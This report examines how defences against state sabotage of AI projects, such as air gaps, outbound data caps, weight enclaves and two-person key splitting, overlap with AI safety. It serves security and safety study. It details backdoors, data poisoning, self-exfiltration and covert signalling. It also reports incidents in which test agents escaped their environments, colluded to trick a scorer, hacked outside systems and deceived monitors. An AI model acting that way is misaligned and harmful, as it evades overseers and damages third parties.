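# Where Defences Against State Sabotage Also Serve AI Safety

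## State sabotage, AI safety and where the two meet

State sabotage of AI is a government's deliberate damage to a rival country's AI project. It ranges from covert tampering with a training run, the long computation in which a model learns, to a missile strike on a data centre. A project that fears such an attack will cut its networks off from the internet, vet its staff, lock down its code and limit who can access the finished model. AI safety developed separately and deals with harm that starts inside a project, because the model pursues goals its developers did not intend, somebody makes a mistake, or the people in charge abuse what they have built. Many defences against sabotage also help against these dangers. Others do nothing about them, and a few make them worse by shutting out people who would have noticed a problem.

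### What a state could do to a rival's project

The most obvious target is the file of model weights, the numbers a model learns in training. Whoever holds the file can run the model or alter it. In a study of how to protect weights, RAND (2024), an American research organisation, compared the cost of training a model with the cost of running it. Training GPT-4, a leading model of 2023, reportedly cost $78 million. Generating a thousand tokens (words or pieces of words) with the finished weights cost an estimated half a cent or less. A state that steals the file therefore avoids almost all of the cost of building and running the model.

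Sabotage instead aims to leave the rival with a worse model or none. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) sets out the options in order of escalation, starting with espionage. At most companies, an unpatched flaw in the office chat software or in an employee's phone would be enough for that. Next comes covert sabotage, in which planted or extorted insiders alter the weights or the training data, or hackers interfere with a training run so that the finished model performs below expectations. The hackers might make chips fail more often, or corrupt the small numerical updates by which a model learns. The paper compares this to Stuxnet, the malicious software that attacked Iran's uranium centrifuges. After that come open cyberattacks on cooling systems and power plants, then physical strikes on datacentres, and finally a wider conflict.

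Covert sabotage deserves the most attention because training is unreliable even when nobody interferes. Two runs with the same recipe can turn out differently, and Hendrycks and colleagues point out that this helps an attacker hide, because a sabotaged run can look like an unlucky one. It can also look like a run that an engineer spoiled by accident. A project that cannot tell these cases apart has both a security problem and a safety problem.

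A state could also plant a backdoor in a model without degrading its performance. A backdoor is hidden behaviour that appears only when a chosen trigger is present, and poisoned training data is one way to create it. The altered model might write subtly flawed code for one customer and sound code for all the others. Defences against this are weak. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a draft standard, requires projects to screen all outside data for poisoned content but concedes that the best available screening is not good enough against a sophisticated attacker.

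*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) cites only nuclear precedents for state sabotage: Allied sabotage of the German bomb effort, American and Israeli cyberattacks on Iran's programme, and American cyber operations against North Korea's. These show that states do sabotage technology they fear, but they support the likelihood of AI sabotage only by analogy. There is firmer evidence that a state could break into an AI developer's systems. RAND lists successful breaches of American intelligence agencies, Google and Microsoft, all of which had invested heavily in security.

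Theft and sabotage call for different defences. In computer security terms, theft breaks confidentiality but leaves the owner with a working model, whereas sabotage attacks integrity (nobody has secretly altered the system) or availability (the system runs when its owner needs it). The weights of a leading model fill terabytes, so a thief has to move a lot of data out, while a saboteur may need to get only a little in, perhaps a few altered files or one changed setting. Hendrycks and colleagues rank weight theft alongside covert attacks on training, reasoning that theft also shrinks a rival's lead. When judging defences, it is still better to treat the two separately, since a project can be well protected against theft but poorly protected against tampering.

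### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

In March 2025, Hendrycks and colleagues published their ladder as part of a theory of deterrence called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), a name that echoes the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. The theory concerns a state that races towards superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. The state can dominate its rivals if it keeps control of the AI, and everyone is in danger, including the rivals, if it doesn't. The rivals therefore have reason to sabotage the project in either case, and because sabotage is comparatively easy, a state that expects it will hold back. Hendrycks and colleagues think the threat is most warranted against an "intelligence recursion", in which a large population of AI systems designs its own successors without human researchers.

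Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, doubt that such threats would work. They argue that nobody has agreed which step in AI development should trigger an attack, that a rival may not detect that step, and that an attacker can't be sure of succeeding or of avoiding a war. Researchers at RAND and elsewhere have raised related objections. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that MAIM works by pre-emption, not retaliation, and that the risk of sabotage can deter even when nobody can prove who did it.

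The two sides disagree about whether the threat of sabotage would restrain anyone. Neither denies that a state might try it, so a project has to plan for an attempt.

MAIM complicates the case for hardening, because it depends on projects staying vulnerable. Hendrycks and colleagues call fortifying large datacentres unwise and want formal understandings against it, modelled on the 1972 treaty that limited American and Soviet missile defences. For MAIM to work, Barnett and Scher write, security must be strong enough to keep models away from terrorists and other non-state groups, yet weak enough for rival states to watch and disrupt each other's work. A project that could keep out the best-equipped intelligence services would upset that balance, and its rivals might take its efforts to do so as a sign of what it intended to build.

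### Security levels and the attackers behind them

Most of this discussion uses the scale from RAND's 2024 study, which sorts attackers into five classes by money, skill and infrastructure. The study lists 38 ways of getting at model weights, reports experts' judgements of which classes could carry out each one, and describes a security level to match each class.

| Level | Attacker the level should stop | Examples |
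|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Hobbyist hackers; untargeted mass attacks |
| SL2 | Professionals making opportunistic, moderate-effort attempts | Individual professional hackers; capable groups on low-priority jobs |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Well-known criminal hacking groups, disgruntled employees, industrial spies |
| SL4 | Leading state hackers on standard operations | Intelligence agencies that can run more than 100 such operations a year |
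| SL5 | The most capable states on their top priorities | The handful of operations such a state cares about most |

RAND says a system at SL1 to SL4 "can likely thwart" the attacker that level is meant to stop. For SL5 it asks only that someone could plausibly claim this, and only for most operations. In 2024 RAND judged SL5 out of reach and expected any project attempting it to need help from national security agencies. Some of the experts thought the SL3 measures would stop everyone, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority operation by a leading state.

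RAND's levels also only measure protection against the theft, copying or mimicry of model weights. The study set integrity and availability aside, so its list of attacks leaves out poisoned training data. A company that announces it has reached RAND's SL3 or SL4 has told the public little about whether a foreign intelligence service could spoil its next training run.

The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit founded in March 2025, is developing a standard for SL5, the top security level. It wants AI companies to be able, by 2028 or 2029, to reach SL5 within six months of deciding to. Version 0.1 of the draft standard, by Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, appeared in March 2026. It is designed to defend against an operation comparable to 1,000 people working for years, with expertise years ahead of the public state of the art, a budget of up to $1 billion and access that a state has built up over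 decades. The standard aims to protect confidentiality, integrity and availability, and the assets it covers include training data, which an attacker could poison, as well as model weights.

The draft is written as additions to a catalogue of security controls from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), and covers networks, buildings, machines, staff and suppliers. Thiergart and colleagues deliberately included only measures that take a long time to put in place, such as shielded buildings and chips with new security features. They also leave large questions open, including whether a private company can vet its employees well enough without government powers.

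Official bodies have begun to address the subject. The agenda for a NIST (2026) workshop on AI datacentre security includes talks on the SL5 draft and on a RAND standard for SL3. In July 2026 NIST also published *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), a draft that analyses threats and security gaps in AI datacentres, and took comments on it until late September.

### The dangers that come from inside

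Thiergart and colleagues wrote their draft chiefly for a company close to automating its own AI research. In such a company, AI models do much of the work of proposing experiments and writing and running code, so the company has to consider whether it can trust its models as well as its staff. The first safety risk is a misaligned model, one that pursues goals its developers did not intend. Opinions differ widely on how likely this is. Barnett and Scher, whose institute favours an international halt to frontier development, regard loss of control as the default outcome if superintelligence comes soon. Thiergart and colleagues claim more narrowly that a misaligned or compromised model may try to sabotage research or copy itself out of the company's systems, and they class such a model as a distinct form of insider threat.

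Accidents in training or testing do not require bad intent. An engineer might load the wrong dataset, a faulty setting might go unnoticed for a month, or a test meant for a closed environment might reach live systems. Security specialists know that such mistakes often help attackers. RAND's list of 38 ways to steal model weights includes exploiting misconfigured systems and finding stray copies of sensitive data on less secure machines, and these weaknesses usually result from honest mistakes.

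The remaining risk is that a few executives, officials or engineers who control the model misuse it for their own ends, up to and including a seizure of power. Security programmes handle this risk poorly because they tend to assume that leaders act in good faith. RAND's SL5 measures include bodyguard-style protection for executives, and the SL5 draft lets a company's own security chief certify its buildings. Thiergart and colleagues themselves say it is an open question whether such self-certification gives meaningful assurance.

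Their draft claims that defences against misaligned or compromised models "substantially overlap" with defences against states. It acknowledges that this version contains no measures specific to misaligned AI, though later versions probably will.

The claim is plausible, within limits. A model that tries to copy itself out has to move the same enormous file through the same exits as a spy stealing it. A model that wants to corrupt an experiment would probably do it as a bribed engineer would, by changing code or data that others trust. The draft makes the connection explicit in one place, where Thiergart and colleagues want metal shielding around the most sensitive machines because a spy could read the machines' electromagnetic emissions, and add that an advanced model might use those emissions to send covert messages.

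Still, they assert the overlap in a single sentence and do not work through it measure by measure, and there are reasons to expect gaps. A foreign service has to break in, but a misaligned model is already running on the project's best-protected machines, with a legitimate reason to read and write code there, so defences against outside intruders do not stop it. Keeping secrets from a state also means letting few people see how the system works, while a misbehaving model or director is easier to catch when more people can look.

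### Two questions to ask of any measure

A defence helps safety if it closes a path that saboteurs share with unsafe models or honest mistakes, but it harms safety if it removes an observer, a test or a means of stopping the system. One measure can do both, and the benefit then does not cancel the loss. A project that makes its weights harder to steal and its model harder to inspect has reduced one danger and raised another, and the two dangers may affect different people.

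A hardware-enforced limit on how much data can leave the machines that hold a model's weights serves both defence against state sabotage and AI safety. It slows a spy, a model copying itself and an employee who starts a huge transfer by mistake, even if nobody detects them. The limit alone does not hinder the people who check the model.

An entrance with two interlocking doors, which stops an intruder from slipping in behind an employee, helps with security but not with AI safety. It does not restrain a model, which does not use doors, or the executives who might misuse the model, because they have passes. It also does not make the system harder to monitor or shut down, so a project can judge it on cost and security alone.

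The outgoing-data limit may also come at safety's expense, depending on how a project complies with it. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer. This text, the chain of thought, gives people and monitoring software a chance to spot a bad intention before the model acts on it, but it also takes up bandwidth. Thiergart and colleagues suggest several ways to stay under the limit, including stripping the reasoning from a model's responses before they leave the protected machines. Monitors outside those machines would then lose the text they most need to read. A project could save the bandwidth and still monitor the reasoning by placing a monitor inside, next to the weights, but the draft does not make this a condition of stripping.

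## Isolated training networks and limits on outgoing data

The simplest way to keep a distant attacker out of a computer is to keep it disconnected from outside networks. This air gap forces a foreign intelligence service to get a person, device or file into the facility, which is slower and riskier than hacking in from abroad. Thiergart and colleagues build the SL5 draft around an air gap and add barriers inside it, so that an attacker who gets in still has trouble getting the model weights out.

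### From the air gap to the weight enclave

The air gap surrounds a network where a company develops and trains its models and uses them for its own work. The network can span several sites, including an office far from the datacentre. Traffic between sites has to pass through at least two encryption devices in a row, made by different manufacturers, so that a flaw in one device does not expose the traffic. Any machine that can reach protected information has to sit in a hardened zone with no wireless equipment, cameras or microphones. Nobody outside the company can use a model that runs on this network. Thiergart and colleagues accept this restriction because they expect leading models to become more valuable for automating research than for serving customers.

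The weight enclaves are more tightly isolated areas inside this network that hold and run the weights. Any work that needs the weights directly takes place there, including training, running the finished model, fine-tuning (further training for a particular purpose) and interpretability research (the study of a model's internal workings). An enclave runs only software that the company has tested and cryptographically signed, staff can't write and try out code there, and only specially vetted people may enter unescorted. Other research stays outside the enclaves. Code that a model writes for an experiment it has designed runs in the wider network, in a confined environment with few privileges.

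Each enclave has to fit in one building. A company may have enclaves at several sites but may not link them directly by network, and staff have to carry large data transfers between them on encrypted physical media. This is a serious obstacle to training one model across several datacentres, because the sites have to exchange updates throughout the run. Thiergart and colleagues concede that such training may be infeasible. Their one suggestion, which they call speculative, is that sites doing reinforcement learning (training by trial, error and reward) could swap updates once a day on physical media. They list as an open question whether any long-distance link could withstand an attack by a state.

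### The outbound cap

Every enclave also has an outbound cap, a hardware limit on how much data can leave it per second. Thiergart and colleagues recommend other defences against theft, such as watching for unusual traffic and for messages hidden in ordinary files, but these work only if a person or program recognises the theft. The cap limits all outgoing traffic, so it slows the theft even if an attacker hides stolen weights inside ordinary answers and nobody notices. Thiergart and colleagues give no figure for the cap. A company has to choose one based on the size of its model and how long it wants a theft to take. This approach assumes that the weights are far larger than the outputs the company needs, and if they aren't, the company needs other controls.

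A cap on outgoing data hinders a misaligned model as much as a spy, because both have to send the same terabytes of model weights through the same connection. The model may be better than a human spy at finding software flaws, and it can work around the clock, but it still can't send data faster than the hardware allows. The company can also impose the cap without first settling whether its model is misaligned, a question on which its staff may well disagree.

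A cap on outgoing data protects only large files. At 100 kilobytes a second, a 5-megabyte archive of source code or notes on a training method can be sent out in 50 seconds, and a few lines of instructions to an accomplice can be sent almost instantly. Physical media used for larger transfers bypass the cap, so the people who approve and move them have to be trustworthy. The cap also does little against sabotage. For AI safety, it makes it very hard for a model to copy itself out, but it hardly restrains a model that does harm from inside the network.

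### An illustrative calculation

If a model's weights fill 2 terabytes and its enclave caps outgoing data at 100 kilobytes a second, a thief who used the whole allowance unnoticed would need 20 million seconds, or about 231 days, to copy them out. These figures are illustrative, and the time depends a good deal on what the thief does and where the company sets the cap.

| Illustrative case, 2-terabyte model | Time for the weights to leave |
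|---|---|
| Thief uses the whole cap of 100 kB/s | 231 days |
| Thief first compresses the weights to a quarter of their size | 58 days |
| Two enclaves hold the model and each leaks half of it | 116 days |
| Thief uses only a tenth of the cap, to stay hidden | 6.3 years |
| Company lowers the cap to 10 kB/s | 6.3 years |

Theft of a compressed copy is the most worrying case. Developers often shrink a model by storing each weight less precisely, which lowers its quality somewhat, and a thief could do the same before sending anything out. A company should therefore base its limit on outgoing data on the size of the smallest version of the model that a thief would still want.

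The cap restricts the company too. If a token takes about 4 bytes, 100 kilobytes a second is 25,000 tokens a second. If each running copy of the model writes 50 tokens a second, the enclave could send out the full output of 500 copies, which is not many for a company that wants AI to do most of its research. If nine tenths of those tokens are chain of thought, the answers alone come to 2,500 tokens, or 10 kilobytes, a second.

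If the company kept the reasoning inside the enclave, it could lower the cap on outgoing data tenfold without losing any answers, and stealing the uncompressed weights would take more than six years instead of 231 days. But it could also leave the cap where it was and run 5,000 copies of the model. Theft would then be no slower than before, and monitors outside the enclave would still have lost the reasoning. A company in a race has an obvious reason to prefer the extra copies, so keeping the reasoning inside does not by itself make the weights safer.

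### Monitors inside the enclave

If the reasoning stays inside the enclave, the monitor that reads it has to be there as well. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a monitoring system in which small detectors check a model's internal activity at every token it writes. They pass suspicious cases to larger automated investigators, which examine the model's actions, its available reasoning and the whole course of its work. The small detectors would have to be next to the weights in any design, because a model's internal activity takes up far more data than its text. OpenAI estimates that monitoring takes roughly 20% as much computing power as the monitored models use. In an enclave of fixed size, this leaves less computing power for research.

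The people who respond to alerts can work outside the isolated network, because a single transcript is small. A transcript of 100,000 tokens takes up about 400 kilobytes, which takes 4 seconds to send under the illustrative cap, or 40 seconds if the company has lowered the cap tenfold. A project could keep routine reasoning inside the network and send out only the transcripts that its monitors flag. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes after its monitoring system surfaces a concern. For the most serious alerts, staff then have 30 minutes to establish that the alarm is false, and otherwise they are expected to pause the activity. A cap of this size would add almost nothing to those times.

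The unflagged reasoning is a harder problem, because stripping it from a response could mean either storing it inside the enclave or deleting it. A company that deletes it can't search it later for a newly discovered kind of misbehaviour. Anthropic needed to search old records in 2026. After finding that a first search of its test records had missed a seven-month-old incident, it widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. An initial scan picked out 9.2 million for one of its Claude models to read more closely. An enclave would need storage for such an archive and spare computing power to search it.

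The rule that only tested and signed code may run in an enclave protects a monitor from tampering, including by the model. It also slows every change to the monitor, so an improved detector may still not be running days after a team discovers a new trick. Signing monitor updates ahead of other code would shorten the delay, though Thiergart and colleagues do not discuss this.

They suggest another way to save bandwidth, which also has a safety benefit. The strongest model could send out only high-level plans for experiments, which less capable models in the wider network would carry out. The strongest model would then have less direct contact with the company's other systems. Reviewers would have a short plan to read but would still need a monitor inside the isolated network to see the reasoning behind it.

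### RAND's sealed centres for finished models

RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) proposes a different kind of isolation for purpose-built SL5 facilities that run trained models but do not train them. The design divides the system into strictly separate parts connected by data diodes, which let data pass in only one direction. It also relies on formal verification, meaning mathematical proof that the protocols between the parts behave as specified.

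A diode restricts the direction of traffic, and a cap restricts its volume. If questions enter a datacentre through a diode, that line can't carry weights out, whatever software an attacker has planted at either end. But a model that answers questions also needs an outgoing line, and a thief who controls the sending machine could send the weights out through a diode on that line. The outgoing line needs a further control, such as a cap or a strict check on what may pass as an answer, so a project could sensibly use both a diode and a cap.

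RAND can ask for more certainty than the SL5 draft because the centres it proposes do less. Their software is fixed, so engineers can verify it thoroughly, whereas a company that trains models changes its code all the time. RAND says such centres could be built today with proven technology. Thiergart and colleagues want security features that today's AI chips lack and that manufacturers would need years to develop. The drawbacks of RAND's approach are limited connectivity, restricted physical access and software that operators can't readily change. RAND recommends the centres only for national security, emergency response and pilot projects.

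Fixed software makes it harder for anyone to disable an AI safety monitor unnoticed, but probably also makes it harder to improve one. The design does not protect against earlier tampering, so a model that a saboteur had already given a backdoor would run normally in such a centre.

### Dangers on the inside of the boundary

An air-gapped project still has to bring in training data, software and equipment. Under the SL5 draft, outside data waits in a physically separate staging area to be screened. The outbound cap does not apply to incoming data. The air gap only ensures that everything brought in passes through a checkpoint, so protection against poisoned data depends on how good the checks are.

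Isolation also does little to prevent damage inside the network. To keep research moving, Thiergart and colleagues allow code that has not passed full human review to run in the wider network, as long as it stays in its confined environment. A misaligned model that got out of that environment could corrupt other experiments or pass messages to models that are supposed to work separately, without anything crossing the outer boundary. A planted program could do the same for a foreign state. Even in the enclaves, an attacker might combine several authorised operations to leak data that none of them would leak alone. Thiergart and colleagues say that current chips have no mechanism to prevent this.

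Isolation also works only if it is set up correctly everywhere a model runs. Test environments are a weak spot because companies build many of them, sometimes through contractors, and use them to try out dangerous abilities. In July 2026, two leading developers disclosed that models under test had reached the internet from environments that should have been isolated.

### The July 2026 incidents

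In July 2026 OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of how well AI models can attack software. To measure the models' full ability, it had made them less likely to refuse such requests and switched off safeguards that protect its public products. The test environment was highly restricted but not air-gapped, because it kept a limited network connection. The agents (models that work through long tasks using software tools) got out of this environment, reached the internet and then broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face detected the intrusion and disclosed it on 16 July, and OpenAI (2026) acknowledged five days later that its models were responsible.

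METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study the risks of advanced AI, sent researchers to investigate. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents, each supposedly alone in its own environment, used an unauthorised message board to help one another cheat. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face, most often to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so that they could trick it. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports more than 70,000 messages.

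OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that the agents also compromised parts of the company's own research infrastructure and gained full administrator access to one of its computing clusters. On an SL5 network, they would have had no internet connection through which to attack Hugging Face. But such a network would not by itself have stopped them from communicating with one another or taking over a cluster on the same side of the air gap. To prevent that, a company has to isolate its workloads from each other as carefully as it isolates the network from the outside world.

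OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own test runs. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the review found three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of real organisations. A partner company, Irregular, had built the test environments. The models were told they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open and neither company had noticed. In the most elaborate case, the model Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that ran on 15 outside systems. Anthropic at first reached two of the three organisations, and neither had detected anything. In August, Anthropic found a fourth incident, from January, in transcripts the review had missed.

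These models did not have to get past any barrier, and checking the connection before each run would have exposed the fault. In April, Anthropic had begun a large security effort that included blocking all outgoing traffic from its own computing clusters by default. According to *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), this effort overlooked tests, especially those in other companies' environments. A project that secures its own buildings but lends its models to a partner with weaker isolation leaves a gap that a foreign intelligence service could also look for.

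The incidents that Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed did not test the outbound cap. Anthropic says that none of its models copied itself out, the agents at OpenAI were trying to pass a test, and what they did needed only small amounts of data. The incidents are better evidence about detection. In late May, an OpenAI team saw an agent using the message board and gaining internet access it should not have had, but the warning did not reach the people who dealt with a related outage in July. The alert that uncovered the whole affair came on 19 July. Greenblatt found that the agents only rarely seemed to want to deceive humans. A state saboteur would take far more care to hide, so a company that needed weeks to understand what its own agents were doing should expect to do worse against one.

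### What the companies paused and changed

OpenAI immediately barred the most advanced models in its research clusters from any work that could run code or use tools with internet access. It soon restored a more limited way of running code, then decided one workload at a time what could safely resume. It also deactivated and encrypted the internal model behind most of the attack and cut off researchers' access to it.

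On 18 August OpenAI announced that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and that its largest planned run was still on hold. The reasons were the incident and early evidence that a forthcoming model, Astra, might cross the company's "Critical" threshold for cyberattack ability.

OpenAI's new rules require stronger isolation for any code that a model writes, and a network where breaking one component is not enough to reach the internet. Monitoring now covers all reinforcement learning and testing with tools for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models in the incident. For Astra, it covers every use with tools. OpenAI says the work has caused great cost and delay, and that it is moving safety and alignment research to the new environments first.

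Anthropic stopped all its cyber tests on 23 July, the day its review began. It resumed them after adding a monitor that blocks an attempted escape before the model's action takes effect, ends the task and alerts a person. It paused the riskier parts of its reinforcement learning for several weeks, and some were still waiting for review at the end of August. It also asked every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to follow a common set of practices. Anthropic wants these partners to:

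- run cyber tests without internet access by default, and verify this before every test;
- have the model itself look for ways out of the environment, under close supervision, before the real test begins;
- state in the instructions which targets and actions the test allows;
- confirm that the task has a solution, because a model that can't solve a task inside its limits tends to look outside them.

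The last of these is an unusual security measure because it addresses why a model would try to leave. OpenAI's experience supports it. Before the incident, 198 of the 898 ExploitGym tasks had not been solved by any of its models, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board during the attack.

The pauses also temporarily stopped the companies from measuring how dangerous their newest models were, which was the purpose of the tests that had gone wrong. In this case, security and safety research both needed better isolation from the start, which would have prevented the interruption.

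### A security lapse or an alignment failure

The newsletter AI as Normal Technology describes a split in how people interpret these events. Computer security practitioners largely see companies that neglected basic precautions. Many people in AI safety see models that pursue a goal past any limit, and they expect the problem to get worse as models become more capable and learn to reason covertly.

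Much of the evidence for a security lapse comes from the companies themselves. OpenAI says that its chain-of-thought monitors were not running on the tests in question, and that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. It also found that the instructions and surrounding software it uses in ChatGPT can make a model over 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure in the same test. The company's missed warnings, which Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) also reports, are also consistent with a lapse. Anthropic believes its own incidents would not have happened if the environments had been isolated as intended.

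The case for an alignment failure rests on what the models did after they got out. OpenAI names four patterns behind the attack: cheating for reward, persistence on seemingly impossible tasks, unauthorised communication, and agents taking on goals from one another. It found that cheating and unauthorised communication became more frequent during a training run that contributed to the main model involved. Some agents wrote in their reasoning that the attack was probably unauthorised but took part anyway, while others with the same opportunity declined.

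In July, Anthropic called its incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because the models had written that they believed everything around them was simulated. It now thinks that claim relied too much on what the models wrote. When researchers reran parts of the Mythos 5 incident with clearer signs that the internet was real, the model acknowledged more risk of harm but mostly carried on, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. In a simulated copy of the situation, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for two newer models. Anthropic is cautious about how far these results apply outside a simulation.

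When Anthropic later ran its chain-of-thought monitors on the Mythos 5 incident, they missed it because they too accepted the model's claim that it was in a simulation. Anthropic's new live monitors, which can block a model's actions, reliably caught the behaviour. A monitor in a weight enclave should therefore check a model's actions as well as its stated reasoning.

The independent investigation by METR and Redwood dealt with the behaviour of OpenAI's agents, and its terms excluded the quality of the company's safeguards. The claim that better monitoring would have caught the attack comes from OpenAI alone. Anthropic has agreed to a separate METR inquiry with wide access to its records.

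The two explanations are compatible, because one concerns how the models got out and the other concerns what they did next. In Anthropic's incidents, the models got out purely because of a configuration mistake. OpenAI's case is less clear. The company had tested its environment, and the agents got past it through previously unknown flaws, but the company had also left its monitors off. Neither company's security failings explain why some models kept attacking systems that they had good reason to think were real.

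How long isolation can hold remains in dispute. AI as Normal Technology treats the incidents as primarily a security problem and argues that known methods would have prevented the attack on Hugging Face. It adds that controlling more capable agents is still an unsolved problem, but is cautiously optimistic that, with enough investment, control can keep up. Researchers cited by Axios doubt that better security controls alone will prevent similar incidents as agents improve. If the optimists are right, a well-built SL5 network could contain a misaligned model for years. If not, the network is most exposed outside the enclaves, where the company's own models write and run the experiments.

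## Restricting who can use or alter the model weights

An air gap and a cap on outbound data make it hard to get model weights out, but they do little to stop misuse by someone authorised to work on the machines that hold the weights. An engineer alone in a weight enclave could run an unapproved copy of the model, or retrain the model to ignore its safety rules and redeploy it, without sending anything across the boundary. A hardened project therefore also limits who can do what with the weights and requires a second person's consent for the most dangerous operations.

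### Custodians, approvals and split keys

Access to the weights can take several forms. Someone who can only query a model can neither copy nor change its weights, someone who can fine-tune it can change them, and someone who holds the unencrypted file can do anything a thief could. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, a proposal for an American government programme, calls for every route to the weights, including those that staff use, to resist both theft and "unilateral modification", meaning a change made by one person alone. Most staff could use a vetted interface that limits how much data it returns, while those who need more freedom would work on an air-gapped network.

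In the SL5 draft, Thiergart and colleagues sort every position in a company into five tiers, according to how close it comes to the weights and the systems that protect them. Custodians form the top tier and have the widest powers. Only they may enter the draft's hardened zones unescorted, and they must escort everybody else, including staff in the second-highest tier. Two authorised people must be present in these zones at all times.

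This rule may make it hard to keep the list of custodians short. Every desk on the isolated network is in a hardened zone, so an ordinary researcher would need either custodian status or a permanent escort. A company with hundreds of researchers would have to make many of them custodians or have its existing custodians spend their time escorting the rest.

Access at AI companies has been much looser than this. According to *Security*, a talk on the website of the research organisation FAR.AI, researchers sometimes still keep weights on their own hardware. Each copy increases the number of people who could take or alter the model without anyone else's approval.

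The draft requires two-person approval for operations on the weights themselves, and at least one of the two must be a custodian. Thiergart and colleagues let each company decide which other commands need this approval. They value the rule partly because they have doubts about private vetting.

A company can enforce the rule with software that holds a request until a second person agrees, but whoever administers that software may be able to bypass it. A stronger method is to encrypt the weights and split the key so that one person's share reveals nothing about the key.

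A company can use a straight line to split a key among three custodians so that any two can recover it. Suppose the key is the number 7. The company picks a random slope, say 3, and gives the custodians the heights of the line at positions 1, 2 and 3, which are 10, 13 and 16. Any two of them can work out the slope from their points and follow the line back to position 0, where its height is 7. A single share is useless because a line can be drawn from one point to any possible key. Real systems use the same idea with enormous numbers and arithmetic that wraps round like a clock. If one custodian is lost, the other two can still recover the key, so the company keeps access to the model.

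A split key protects the weights only while they are stored. Chips have to decrypt the weights to use them, and after that the company depends on controlling what the chips run. The draft's ban on interactive coding inside enclaves helps with this. A second person can read a finished program and reject it, but can't give informed consent in advance to a live session, because the engineer chooses each command after seeing the result of the last one.

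Some of these controls already exist in milder form. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) describes a lab that requires several people's consent for access to especially sensitive assets, limits how much data can leave employees' devices and restricts how long privileged accounts can stay logged in. The lab designed its security to resist non-state attackers and unsophisticated insiders, not skilled insiders or foreign states. Its own AI model occasionally gets access to fairly sensitive internal resources, and that access can widen while the model is in service, so a list of custodians that covers only people would be incomplete.

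### The safety risks these limits reduce

A thief who takes the weights also escapes the safeguards the developer built around them. In a 2024 talk, *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*, the head of Palisade Research, a non-profit that studies AI misuse, said his group had removed the safety training from Llama 2, a model whose weights Meta had released, for a few hundred dollars. Llama 2 was weak even then, but the method needs only the weights and some computing power, and a thief would have both. The speaker also said that many safety plans depend on the developer running a possibly misaligned model cautiously, and that an organisation desperate enough to steal one is unlikely to be cautious.

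Two-person approval helps here only against thieves who need an insider's permission. A hacker who finds a flaw in the access system, or a forgotten second copy of the weights, needs nobody's approval. According to *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026), stealing a model in internal use is probably no easier than stealing one offered to the public, and may be harder. Strict rules for research staff therefore achieve little if the company's product servers have weaker ones.

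The same approvals hinder unauthorised internal deployment, in which someone runs copies of a model outside the company's tests and monitoring. This might be a spy, an engineer in a hurry or a misaligned model that has taken over a staff account. If decrypting the weights takes two people's key shares, none of them can do it alone. OpenAI used a related control when it encrypted one of its models after the July 2026 incident. These limits do not help when someone with permission to use a model asks it for something harmful. *Risk Reporting* warns that internal models can greatly increase the damage an insider does, and an insider can get much of that help by asking a model questions.

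Altering a model is in one respect easier than stealing it, because no large file has to leave the company. If an engineer with access to the company's chips spent the few hundred dollars that Palisade did, the expense would be hard to notice among the day's running costs. Under the SL5 draft, a fine-tuning run is a program that the company has to test and sign, so secretly removing a model's safety training would take an accomplice or a careless reviewer. A saboteur could still add a few poisoned examples to a legitimate run, and a second signature won't catch them unless the approver also checks the data. A company that trusts its model may also watch it less closely, so an altered copy could operate for some time before anyone noticed.

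Strict access controls may also protect a lead over rivals, and with it the time to be careful. Situational Awareness, a 2024 essay series on the race to build human-level AI, argues that a lead of one to two years leaves a reasonable margin for safety work, while a lead of one to two months leaves none. Its author worries most about the theft of a model that can automate AI research, because a rival that had been far behind could begin improving its own models at once, and both sides would then cut corners on safety.

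This argument has two weak points. First, restricting access to the weights does not make a company with a safe lead use that lead to be more cautious. Second, the lead depends on more than the weights. Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, report that between 2012 and 2023 better methods halved the computing power needed for a given level of language-model performance about every eight months. Those methods are in code, documents, conversations and people's heads, so restricting access to the weights does not protect them. Two-person approval for access to the weights would not have stopped the former Google engineer who, according to *AI Security Priorities* (2026), was convicted after stealing thousands of pages of trade secrets for China's benefit, including chip designs and software for training models.

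### The arithmetic of a second approver

Suppose each of two approvers has a 1% chance of serving an attacker, whether knowingly or through a stolen login. If they are independent, the chance that both do is 0.01%, a hundredth of the risk with a single approver. Otherwise, it is 1% multiplied by the chance that the second serves an attacker given that the first does. That conditional chance can be anywhere from 1% to nearly 100%.

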